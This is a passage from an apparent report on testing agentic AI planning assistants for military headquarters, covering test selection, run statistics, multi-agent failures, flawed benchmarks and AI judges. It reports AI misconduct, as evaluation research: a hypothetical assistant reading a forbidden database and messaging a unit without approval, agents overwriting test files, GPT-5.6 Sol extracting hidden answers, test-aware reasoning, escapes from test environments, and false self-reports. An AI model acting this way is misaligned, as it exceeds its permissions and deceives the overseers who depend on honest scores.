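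Results vary between runs, so each configuration has to be tested many times. If a bad pair of settings causes a failure in only 5 per cent of runs, a single run will probably miss it. The team needs 59 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once, so 14 configurations would take 826 runs. This is manageable, but the runs would produce a list of faults, not a failure rate for the assistant in service. The array gives rare combinations as much weight as common ones, and it may include some that no headquarters would use.

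### A profile that selects the tests

Instead of a single level, a system could have a profile with several entries. Each entry determines whether the system needs a particular *test module*, a reusable set of tests for one kind of risk. Part of the profile for the version of the assistant that acts unless stopped might look like this.

| Entry | The assistant | Module |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Can send movement orders | Attempts to make it send orders beyond its authority |
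| Reach of tools | Reads fuel, transport and parts feeds and writes to the command system | False reports and hidden instructions in every feed |
| Reversibility | Nobody can quickly recall a reserve that has left | More runs, and a lower permitted failure rate, for such moves |
| Time to intervene | Ten minutes | Trials with busy officers and failing radio links |
| Memory | Keeps notes for months | The planning problems again, with old and misleading notes |
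| Delegation | None | None |

The advising version would not need the tests that try to make it send orders, but it would need the same tests of feeds and memory. Another company's fuel planner could also take the module of memory tests, and a buyer could compare the two products on that module even though they do different jobs. A common harness like the one requested in MYSTIC DEPOT could run most of the test modules, though not the trials with officers.

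A profile can also guide the order in which a division adds permissions. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) compares testing autonomous military systems to training hospital doctors. Testers would certify the least risky ability first and field it under supervision. Meanwhile, the system would record what it would have done with its riskier abilities, and it would gain these as the record improved. The division could use the version that advises while the version that acts unless stopped runs in the background.

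The profile is only useful if it is accurate. Porter and colleagues report that when the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked acquisition programmes whether they involved AI, it received no replies, although it had counted several hundred that did. They suggest budgets or politics may have played a part. Sellers also have reasons to describe their systems in ways that avoid an expensive module. Testers should therefore read the permissions from the configuration and try the forbidden actions to check that the software blocks them.

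Separate modules can also miss faults that appear only in combination. The assistant might cope with old notes and with false reports, but fail when an old note makes a false report look plausible. A covering array across the modules could catch some of these faults. Testers would still need an exercise with the complete system, especially before letting it send orders.

A trial could show whether the approach works. Two teams would independently write profiles for, say, twenty agents with different tools and supervision. If the teams often disagreed about which modules an agent needed, the profile entries would be too vague to use. Testers would then run every module on every agent, including those its profile would skip, and put the agents through realistic exercises. The profile would be worth using if the skipped modules revealed few serious faults and the selected ones predicted faults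 in the exercises better than equally expensive tests chosen by autonomy level alone. If the skipped modules often revealed serious faults, testers would have to change the selection rules and test the new rules on different agents.

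## Do test runs predict how the whole system will behave?

Whichever test modules a division chooses, they will cover a few hundred or a few thousand runs, and staff will then use the assistant in situations that nobody tested. To predict how it will behave in those situations, testers usually make four assumptions. They assume that they can sort a system's behaviour into classes and try a few cases from each, and that they can specify its inputs beforehand. They also assume that repeated runs are independent draws from a stable process, and that tests of the parts predict how the assembled system will behave. Richard and colleagues argue from the properties of agents that agentic systems weaken all four assumptions. Other researchers have measured some of the effects, mostly on civilian tasks.

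### Two moves that look alike

Nobody can test every input, so testers divide inputs into classes whose members should all produce the same kind of behaviour. If a program must reject negative fuel figures, a tester tries one or two negative numbers and the values on either side of zero, where programmers often make mistakes. This works because the program follows the same instructions for every negative number.

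Richard and colleagues describe two proposals from a force-allocation system that show how testing one proposal of each type can fail. One moves a maintenance unit from one support area to another. The other moves the unit that screens the main effort, meaning the unit that watches and guards the approaches to the force making the main attack. This unit would leave an hour before the attack begins, when that force is most vulnerable. Both proposals reassign one unit, and both might have enough fuel and a clear road. A tester who sorts proposals by type of order would put them in the same class, test only the maintenance move, and miss the dangerous one.

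A tester who knows the division would sort by consequence instead and separate screening units from maintenance units. This helps, but consequences depend on the situation as well as the unit. A maintenance unit matters as much as a screening unit if it is the only one that can pull tanks out of a ford the attack has to cross. The tester can list the units and feeds, but the assistant could combine them into too many plans to list or sort by hand. Forty units, ten possible tasks and twelve possible start times give 4,800 single moves and more than 11 million pairs of moves.

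Two wordings of the same request can lead to different behaviour. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on 165 general research and file-handling tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They reworded every instruction in five ways meant to keep its meaning. Some models did noticeably worse on the reworded tasks, and the newest models generally improved only modestly. A language model wrote the new versions, so a few may have changed the task slightly. Still, a tester who has tried "find a unit for the airfield" should not assume that "the airfield needs a unit" will give the same result.

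### Inputs that the assistant chooses

In an ordinary test, the tester chooses what information the system receives, but an agent chooses some of it itself, which makes results harder to interpret. Suppose the team cuts the fuel data feed to see how much the assistant depends on it. In some runs the assistant searches the maintenance records instead, and in others it asks the units directly. If the success rate falls by ten percentage points, the team cannot tell how much of the fall comes from the missing feed and how much from errors in the other sources.

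A system that chooses its sources influences how complete its information is. Richard and colleagues give the example of a naval system that decides which ships and aircraft to query, based on its estimate of where its information has gaps. If it overlooks a gap, it sends no query to fill it, and nothing in its output shows that something is missing. The tester therefore needs an independent record of what the system could have found.

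Checks on the format of inputs are less useful for agentic systems than for conventional software, because a status report can contain a hidden instruction even when every field is in the right place and every number is in the permitted range.

Rabanser and colleagues injected faults, such as failed connections and rejected logins, into the agents' tools with a probability of 20 per cent. In separate runs they renamed fields and changed date formats. Most models did nearly as well as they did without the disturbances. Agents therefore seem to cope with broken tools and unfamiliar formats better than the theoretical argument would suggest. But a broken tool usually returns an error message, and an agent may get no such warning that a fuel figure is two days old. The team also left out deliberate attacks, which a military tester would have to include.

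Testers can regain some control by freezing the content of every source and logging what the assistant reads. They can then explain each result, though only for the content they froze.

### Long chains of steps

Each step an agent takes uses the output of the step before. The simplest model treats the steps as independent and assumes that a task succeeds only if every step does. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 99 per cent per step, a 50-step task succeeds 60.5 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, it succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Small differences in reliability per step, which a short test can hardly detect, therefore become large differences over a long task.

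Real agents can do better or worse than this model predicts. An agent that checks its work can fix a mistake before it does harm. If the assistant corrects four out of five of its mistakes, the share of steps with an uncorrected mistake falls from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and the assistant completes 90 per cent of 50-step tasks instead of 60.5 per cent. The results with broken tools suggest that agents often recover, at least when an error message alerts them. Some steps may also be unnecessary, so mistakes in them don't affect the outcome.

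But a long record can fill up with old figures and abandoned plans that mislead the model. If reliability fell to 98 per cent per step in the second half of each task, the assistant would complete only 47 per cent of tasks. A tester who has measured only single steps has to run whole tasks to find out which of these cases applies.

If an agent solves a task in 90 per cent of runs, and the runs are independent, it solves the task eight times in a row only 43 per cent of the time. A division that asked an agent this reliable for a fuel plan every three hours, or eight times a day, would get at least one bad plan on most days.

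This calculation applies to one task and can mislead when 90 per cent is an average over many. Of two agents that average 90 per cent, one might solve nine tasks out of ten every time and always fail the tenth, while the other might solve every task 90 per cent of the time. The consistent agent would succeed eight times in a row on 90 per cent of the tasks, and the erratic one on 43 per cent. A division can keep the consistent agent away from the task it always fails, but it can't avoid the erratic agent's failures this way because they might occur on any task.

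Real agents seem to fall between having the same chance of success on every task and consistently passing or failing each one. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, the same 100 retail customer-service tasks twice. In their basic set-up, it succeeded in 54 per cent of attempts and solved 38 per cent of the tasks both times. An agent with a 54 per cent chance on every task would have solved 29 per cent of them both times, while a perfectly consistent agent would have solved 54 per cent.

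### What 300 runs are worth

Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and measured how consistent the outcomes were. They scored each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged the scores over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low to moderate for every model, even though the researchers had turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words wherever the company allowed it. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less.

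The agents took similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. The order hardly matters for some office tasks, but for the reassignment assistant it matters a great deal whether the screening unit leaves before or after its replacement arrives.

Rabanser and colleagues also combined consistency, robustness and the agents' ability to predict their own failures into one reliability score. Across models released over 24 months, this score rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. The trend depends on how they weighted the parts and on the single scaffold they used for each benchmark, so it is weaker evidence than the inconsistency.

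Testers have to repeat their runs, but repeats of one scenario provide less information than the same number of runs on different scenarios. Statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. The correlation is 0 if the result of one run doesn't help predict the next, and 1 if all runs of a scenario end the same way.

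If a test runs each of 30 scenarios ten times, and the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 300 runs then carry as much information as about 55 independent ones. If the assistant succeeds in 90 per cent of the runs, the correct margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, but a tester who ignores the correlation will report 3.4.

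The tester can do much better with the same 300 runs by using more scenarios.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 5.5 | 55 |
| 60 | 5 | 3 | 100 |
| 100 | 3 | 2 | 150 |
| 300 | 1 | 1 | 300 |

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for agents. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran two search agents 64 times on each GAIA question and found correlations between 0.30 and 0.77. At ten runs per scenario, 300 runs would then be worth 80 independent ones at the lowest correlation and 38 at the highest. The highest correlation came from GPT-5 on the easiest questions, and the lowest from the older GPT-4o on the hardest, where it was right only 6.6 per cent of the time. A high correlation means that the agent behaves predictably on each question, which is good for the user but leaves the tester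 little to learn from repeating it.

Mustahsan and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of runs, the average score is always more precise when testers use more questions and repeat each one fewer times. But a tester who runs each question only once cannot tell an erratic agent from a consistent one. A sensible plan for testing the assistant would be to run many scenarios two or three times each, and the few most dangerous ones, such as those with a screening unit, much more often.

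The design effect applies when the scenarios represent a wider range of situations, as they nearly always do. In the fuel claim of the assurance case, the team counted 5,000 runs as 500, one for each problem. This is the most cautious choice because it assumes a correlation of 1 between runs of the same problem. At a correlation of 0.5, the 5,000 runs would count as about 900 independent runs.

Repeating a test also affects comparisons between products. In *Do Repetitions Matter?* (2025), Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues gave eight models 105 mathematics problems three times each, in two languages and with two styles of prompt. Ten of the twelve single-run rankings put at least one pair of models in a different order from the three runs combined. The standard error shrank by only about 5 per cent from one run to three, because the problems stayed the same.

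The models tested had no tools, and the researchers had left more randomness in their answers than a careful user might. The combined ranking is also only a rough standard, since it rests on three runs. The largest gaps between models were statistically significant with either one run or three. A buyer can therefore trust a large lead after one run, but one run is not enough to choose between two close bids.

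All these calculations assume that the process stays the same from run to run. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) describes an experiment with teams of two, four or eight coding agents, with ten runs of each configuration. The agents' messaging did not drift within a batch of runs, but the researchers found drift between sessions. Ten runs in one afternoon may therefore understate how much the results will vary over a month. Ten runs were also often too few, as 93 of the 172 sets of runs fell short of the precision rule the researchers had set in advance. They decided against more runs because their main conclusions combined many sets, but a buyer who cares about one configuration cannot combine sets in this way.

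### From tested parts to the assembled system

Engineers usually test parts first and then concentrate on the connections between them. This saves work because they specify the connections in advance. If a fuel calculator takes litres and the feed supplies litres, the calculator should behave in the system as it did when tested alone. Agents, however, often connect through prose that one agent writes during the run and another has to interpret, so the receiving agent may get inputs that its testers never gave it.

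A hypothetical later version of the reassignment assistant delegates work to three agents. The supply agent plans for the whole engineer company to leave the river crossing at six in the morning. The repair agent schedules work on the airfield from seven. The intelligence agent relies on the company's drones to watch the crossing until noon. Each plan is sound by itself, but the company cannot carry out all three. Richard and colleagues describe a similar conflict and point out that no test of a single agent can reveal it. In a traditional headquarters, the officers responsible for each plan would probably discover the conflict by talking to each other, but here the software has replaced those conversations.

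If each of the three agents produced a sound plan 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three plans would be sound 86 per cent of the time. The whole system could do worse, because sound plans can conflict, or better, if the agent that combines the plans catches mistakes.

Mistakes can also gain credibility as agents pass them on. The supply agent may write that the company probably has enough fuel, and the next agent may shorten this to "fuel sufficient". According to the studies that Richard and colleagues reviewed, whether an error grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself. Testing the supply agent alone would therefore not show how much harm its mistakes will do.

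Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) provide the largest collection of evidence on such failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They analysed 1,642 recorded runs from seven software frameworks for teams of agents, and sorted the failures into 14 kinds. Failure rates ranged from 41 to 86.7 per cent. System design accounted for 44.2 per cent of the failures, problems between agents for 32.3 per cent, and poor checking of results for 23.5 per cent.

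The 32.3 per cent probably overstates how many failures arise from communication. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) attributes nearly two-thirds of this category to agents drifting from their task or acting against their own stated reasoning, which can also happen when an agent works alone. Withholding information or ignoring another agent's input accounted for only 2.7 per cent of all failures. The models were also old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the failure rates are no guide to current systems. The kinds of failure are more likely to last, and testers can use them as a checklist.

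Cemri and colleagues list 14 kinds of failure, but *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a tester cannot predict from a system's design alone which kind it is most likely to show. The tester still has to run the whole system.

Tests of the whole system can also mislead if the effect is smaller than the noise, as Kaliyev and Maryanskyy found in their own experiment. They tested whether an agent does better when it can learn from failed attempts in a shared store. In one version, the agent received a summary of earlier failures before it started. In another, the software let the agent repeat a failed action but added a warning to the result. A third version had no sharing.

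On the first attempt at each task the store was still empty, so the versions should have done about equally well. But over 100 tasks the version with summaries beat the version with warnings by 18 percentage points, a statistically significant difference even after correcting for multiple comparisons. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the same tasks, the version with summaries was 3 points behind, and they withdrew their explanation of the first result. The two versions that were most strictly identical on the first attempt differed by 10 points in one experiment and zero in the other. Combining both experiments gives a difference of 5 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −2 to 12.

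Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then compared that interval with ten published gains from ways of coordinating agents. Seven were smaller than 12 points, the top of the interval. This does not show that the effects were smaller than the systems' own run-to-run variation, although Richard and colleagues cite it as evidence that they were. The ten results, from eight papers, used other models, tasks and measures, and Kaliyev and Maryanskyy call the comparison an illustration rather than a verdict. The variation also depends on the task, and it nearly disappeared in a smaller trial with airline customers. Any of the seven gains could be real, but each needs to be repeated on its own model and tasks before a buyer relies on it.

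For a division, this matters most when a seller claims that several agents plan better than one. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy estimate that detecting a 5-point gain under their conditions would take about 1,000 tasks, each tried with both versions. It may be easier to do without the extra agents. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* cites research in which single agents with the same tools and information often matched or beat teams of agents, at much lower cost.

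### Narrower claims and better tests

A division can reduce the number of situations its tests have to represent by narrowing the operating envelope. For example, it might let the assistant move only support units that have no part in an operation in the next twelve hours, and have the scaffold block every other proposal. The testers would then need to know whether the block works, but not how the assistant treats a screening unit.

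Richard and colleagues take this idea from driverless cars. Carmakers declare the weather, roads and speeds a car is designed for, then sample test scenarios from that range. Richard and colleagues warn that a battlefield is harder to describe in advance, and that an enemy will look for situations the envelope does not cover. The block also depends on the division's records. If a commander gave the maintenance unit a role in the attack twenty minutes ago and nobody has recorded it, the software will treat the unit as free. The division may also exclude the moves its planners most want help with.

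Within the envelope, testers can establish a baseline by running a fixed set of scenarios several times, on different days, and recording how much the success rate, the order of actions and the time taken vary. If a later version falls outside this range, the system's behaviour has probably changed. A baseline can also show a commander how much the plans will differ between two staffs with the same problem. It does not show that any of the plans are good. An assistant that sent the screening unit away in every run would get full marks for that task on Rabanser and colleagues' consistency measure.

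The team can test the connections between agents by injecting faults at the handovers. It might delay or remove the supply agent's message, or replace it with one that is out of date, wrong by a factor of ten, or more confident than the evidence allows. It would then check whether the next agent questions the fault or passes it on. Testing five kinds of fault at three handovers, with 20 runs of each combination, takes 300 runs. The results show where the system stops an error and where it lets one through, but not how often such errors will occur in service, because the team chose the faults and their frequency. They also cannot reveal a conflict between messages that are all correct.

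Only a test of the assembled system can reveal that kind of conflict. Testers should give the agents problems where resources are scarce, so that two of them are likely to need the same trucks or the same hour on the road, and should judge the combined plan rather than each agent's contribution. Such tests are expensive, and Richard and colleagues report that the number required rises exponentially with the number of agents. When a test fails, the cause can be hard to find. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure, because several causes often act together. Component tests predict the whole system's behaviour poorly, but they remain useful because they help engineers find the faulty part.

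Testers could find out how far to trust their results by writing down predictions before an exercise. One team would see only the component results for perhaps twenty different agentic systems and predict how often each assembled system would succeed on new problems. A second team would make the same predictions from bench runs of the assembled systems, with 95 per cent margins of error that allow for repeated scenarios. If the first team did no better than someone who guessed the same average for every system, armed forces should stop using component results as forecasts. If the exercise results fell within the second team's margins for nearly all the systems, a division would have good reason to rely on bench runs, at least under the conditions the tests covered. If the results often fell outside those margins, the testers would have to widen them or make the bench more like the exercise,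 then try again with new systems.

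## Does a score measure the capability it names?

A success rate is useful only if testers can tell a success from a failure. They call the means of doing so an *oracle*. A calculator can be the oracle for a program that converts litres into gallons. An oracle for the reassignment assistant is much harder to find, a difficulty software engineers call the *oracle problem*.

Suppose an AI assistant must plan how to get engineers to an airfield by six in the morning. The testers could compare its plan with an experienced planner's best plan, but they would reject an equally good plan that used a different unit. They could instead write down the limits that every acceptable plan must respect, such as having enough fuel for the road, and have software check them. All the good plans would pass, but so would a plan that left the river crossing undefended if nobody had thought to require its defence.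 Or they could have several planners judge each plan, but this is slow and the planners may disagree.

All three methods assess the finished plan. Richard and colleagues warn that this hides failures along the way, such as unsafe actions and calls to the wrong tool.

### One run, two verdicts

In a hypothetical run, the version of the assistant that acts after approval must find engineers for the airfield. It may read only its own division's feeds, and it may not send anything to a unit until an officer approves.

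| Step | What the assistant does | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the status reports and finds an idle engineer company | Yes |
| 2 | Asks for the company's fuel figure and gets one that is two days old | Yes |
| 3 | Opens a neighbouring division's supply database and finds this morning's figure, which is too low | No, it may read only its own division's feeds |
| 4 | Messages the company to refuel | No, the officer has not approved anything |
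| 5 | Proposes the move, which the officer approves | Yes |
| 6 | Sends the order | Yes |

The company reaches the airfield at half past five with fuel to spare, so the run passes if the testers score only the outcome. If they score each step, it fails on the two forbidden steps, without which the company would not have had enough fuel. An assistant that kept to the rules might have reported that it had no reliable fuel figure, and would have failed the outcome test. A buyer who ranked the two assistants by outcome would choose the one that broke the rules.

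Four of the six steps were permitted, but an average of 67 per cent would be meaningless because a forbidden step should fail the whole run.

Testers can catch some forbidden steps by comparing the whole environment before and after the run, including the parts the task should not touch. They would find the message to the company this way, but they would miss that the assistant had read the neighbouring division's database, because reading leaves the data unchanged. To catch that, they need a log of every tool call.

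Scoring steps can also be too strict. Testers who compare each run with a single reference sequence will fail an assistant that checks the road before the fuel instead of after it. Richard and colleagues recommend defining classes of permitted trajectories instead. For example, the rule "no message to a unit before approval" applies to any plan, however the assistant words it, and software can check the rule if the log records messages and approvals as separate events.

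### Faulty benchmarks

Scoring often goes wrong even in civilian benchmarks, whose tasks are much simpler than military planning. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) set out two conditions for a sound benchmark in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to test. *Outcome validity* means that the scorer passes a run if and only if the agent completed the task. They turned these conditions into a checklist, added a part on reporting, and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting.

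Some of the errors were large. On the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, 38 per cent of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that cannot be changed. The scorer passes an agent on these tasks if it leaves the booking data unchanged. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38 per cent, while one built on GPT-4o scored 35 per cent. The assistant's benchmark could have the same flaw, because in some scenarios the right decision is to leave every unit where it is. An assistant that had crashed would pass all of those scenarios.

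On SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, agents could overwrite the files that contained the tests and score 100 per cent without solving any tasks. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points because it used too few kinds of input. Errors can also make agents look worse than they are. OSWorld used live websites for some of its tasks, and after the sites changed, 13 of the 46 tasks in its web-browser section no longer worked, which lowered one agent's score in that section by 28 points.

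Zhu and colleagues chose benchmarks that leading AI companies use or that had won academic prizes, so the flaws are not confined to obscure work. When they applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark still in development, they removed 33 percentage points of overestimation. Other developers have since used the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports against it for a benchmark on which agents try to improve published machine-learning results. A separate agent computes the scores on data that the tested agent cannot see. The main gap reported is the lack of human results for comparison.

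A benchmark can fail even when its developers set out to fix an earlier one. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a set of harder programming tasks from real software projects. OpenAI withdrew this advice in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated review, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks. Experienced software engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249.

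Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected correct programs. Others checked too little and passed incomplete ones. Some instructions left out a requirement or misled the model. The human reviewers were more than twice as likely as the automated review to name weak tests as a task's main problem, which suggests that automated review is more likely to miss tests that are too easy.

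The best models' pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70 per cent, so at least ten points of the top score must have come from broken tasks, through weak tests, lucky guesses or remembered solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

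OpenAI sells models that are scored on such benchmarks, but an outsider reached a similar conclusion. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an audit of the whole set that found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. That figure should be lower than OpenAI's because it excludes tasks that are too easy to pass.

### Three results for one model

In the previous cases, the benchmark's developers had made a mistake. Testers can also get very different results from the same runs depending on how they treat cheating. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks in June (METR, 2026). METR reports a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

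METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| How METR counts the cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
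| Not at all, by discarding those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, so it was not a neutral choice. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models, but based this on the general trend and other scores OpenAI had provided.

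A military buyer would have to make the same choice. Counting forbidden shortcuts as failures shows how well the assistant works within its rules, while counting them as successes gives a better idea of what it could do if it broke the rules, which matters to whoever sets its permissions. The buyer should decide before the test which of these it wants to measure, and should ask for the number of runs with a forbidden shortcut as well as the score.

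Other testers have found less cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched test records at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On two public benchmarks, cheating produced a successful result in about 0.3 per cent of runs. On CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench, the figure was 4.8 per cent, because some models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the flaw the task was about. These are minimum figures, since the search may have missed cases, and they come from older runs.

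Hamin and Edelman recommend closing loopholes, stating in the task what is forbidden, and reviewing the records. CAISI's team had too many records to read by hand, so it had AI models search them for known kinds of cheating, according to *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. People then checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

### An AI model as the judge

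Many testers also use AI models to score ordinary runs. The judge is usually a language model that receives the goal, the trajectory and a *rubric*, which is a written list of what counts as good or bad. It returns a verdict, often with reasons. It can read thousands of runs overnight and, unlike a fixed rule, can accept a good plan that nobody had foreseen. Some judges inspect the environment for evidence before they decide. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which this made the judges nearly as reliable as people on software tasks.

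*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of 12 AI judges with those of six experts on whether agents had succeeded in 1,302 runs on websites. At least 30 per cent of the runs that each judge passed were failures. The benchmarks' own scoring rules were right about 84 per cent of the runs they passed, but they passed only 56 per cent of the successful runs. One rule rejected a correct answer because the agent had given the name of a national park in a full sentence.

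If the judge's errors were the same for every agent, testers could correct for them. Multiplying the success rate the judge reports by its precision removes the failures it passed, and dividing by its recall adds back the successes it missed. For a judge built on GPT-4o, the correction factor is 0.698/0.831, or 0.84. The table applies this correction to four agents on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks in the study.

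| Agent's model | Experts | AI judge | AI judge, corrected | Scoring rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 53.8% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 44.2% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 23.2% | 18.4% |

The correction works well for three of the agents but leaves Qwen2.5-VL 11 points too high. The judge's scores for this agent were unusually inflated, and an average correction cannot remove the extra inflation. Both the judge and the scoring rules rank Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts rank it clearly below. A buyer who relied on either automatic method, or both, could have chosen the worse agent.

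The judges often accepted the agent's account of its own work. In one case, an agent reported applying a search filter when it had not, and the judge repeated the claim. A judge of the reassignment assistant might likewise accept the words "fuel confirmed" without looking for the fuel figure.

The judges were even worse at detecting side effects, which are unnecessary actions that could do harm. The published figures cover a judge built on a small model, GPT-4o mini. In its best-scoring set-up without screenshots or page structure, it flagged 76 per cent of the runs with side effects, but about 93 per cent of its warnings were false. All these models date from early 2025 or before. Newer ones may well do better, but testers would have to show that on their own tasks. Human experts also disagreed on some runs. When a second expert reviewed a portion of them, the two agreed on success 89.3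 per cent of the time, and planners would probably agree less often about a reassignment.

Verdicts can also depend on how the tester words the rubric. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had AI judges decide whether agents had followed a safety policy. They kept the trajectories the same and reworded the policy, for example by moving its exceptions to the beginning. Three people checked that each new version kept the original meaning. With four small, recent models as judges, rewording changed up to 9.1 per cent of verdicts, on top of those that changed when the researchers repeated the same request.

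A judge that ignored the policy would pass this test, so Weng and colleagues also switched from a strict policy to a lenient one. The switch changed between 32 and 71 per cent of verdicts, nearly all in the expected direction. The policy therefore did affect the verdicts, but so did changes that should not have mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger judge, changed no more verdicts after rewording than on repeated requests. Even so, 31 per cent of its verdict changes were unreasonable changes on cases that people found clear.

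*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a cruder test on medical conversations. The researchers reversed the meaning of the rubric, which should have reversed every verdict, but only 16.8 per cent of verdicts changed in the cases with Gemma and 32.2 per cent in those with Llama. A small model had written the reversed rubrics, so some may have been faulty, and judging a conversation differs from judging an agent's actions. Testers can still run this check on any judge before they use it, and it takes little effort.

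Richard and colleagues warn that an opponent who can influence a system's output may also be able to mislead the judge. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently than it would in service. METR noticed that Sol reasoned about its test environment.

### Realistic tools in a closed environment

To find out what an agent will do in service, testers need to give it tools that work like the real ones. But the more the tools resemble the real ones, the more harm the agent can do if something goes wrong. Richard and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed failures in their evaluation programmes in July 2026. Agents under test had reached real systems outside the test environment. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that one of these was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that the incident reinforced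 calls for tests that are closer to real conditions and give models fewer chances to manipulate them.

It is difficult to make a test both controlled and realistic. If testers cut the internet connection, an agent cannot look up the answers, as some did in CAISI's tests, or attack anyone outside. Its sources also stay the same between runs, which would have kept OSWorld's tasks from breaking. But an assistant that has live connections in service may behave differently there than it did in the test, where it never had to handle a feed renamed overnight or a unit that answered a question with another question.

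A reasonable compromise for the reassignment assistant would be to copy the division's real reports into a closed network through a one-way link and send the assistant's orders to simulated units. Before the first run, a separate team would check that nothing can leave the network, and somebody would have the authority to stop the test. The simulated units would still follow orders more reliably than real ones, so the division would also need an exercise with real units in which a person passes on every order.

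### Civilian guidance

Government bodies outside defence have begun to write guidance on testing agents, though it mostly covers automated tests. In January 2026, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented draft voluntary practices for testing language models and agents, covering how to choose a benchmark for a stated purpose, run it, and analyse and report the results. CAISI hopes the guidance will also help with procurement, but acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective of an evaluation. It planned further guidelines for other kinds of test. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers sent CAISI their findings on the reliability of agents.

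NIST also recommends that evaluators share their test records, or at least the configuration and how they reviewed the runs, so that others can find cheating. This would be harder for a military programme, but it could share the records with cleared testers in another service. Researchers at NIST are also developing probes that sit inside an agent's workflow and check whether its sources support its factual claims. Such a probe could compare "fuel confirmed" with the actual figure and record the result.

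The main international forum, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. It published a list of agreed practices and open questions in February, according to CAISI's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), its first full guidance, followed in July. It explains how to design, program, run and debug automated evaluations, which it says are often graded by a language model.

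Members of the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have also tested agents together. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), published by the network, describes a joint exercise led by the United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. UK AISI, a member, expects common guidance to make evaluations easier to compare. Armed forces could adopt much of this for their test benches and reports, but they would still have to define a good reassignment themselves.

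### Which scores can support acceptance

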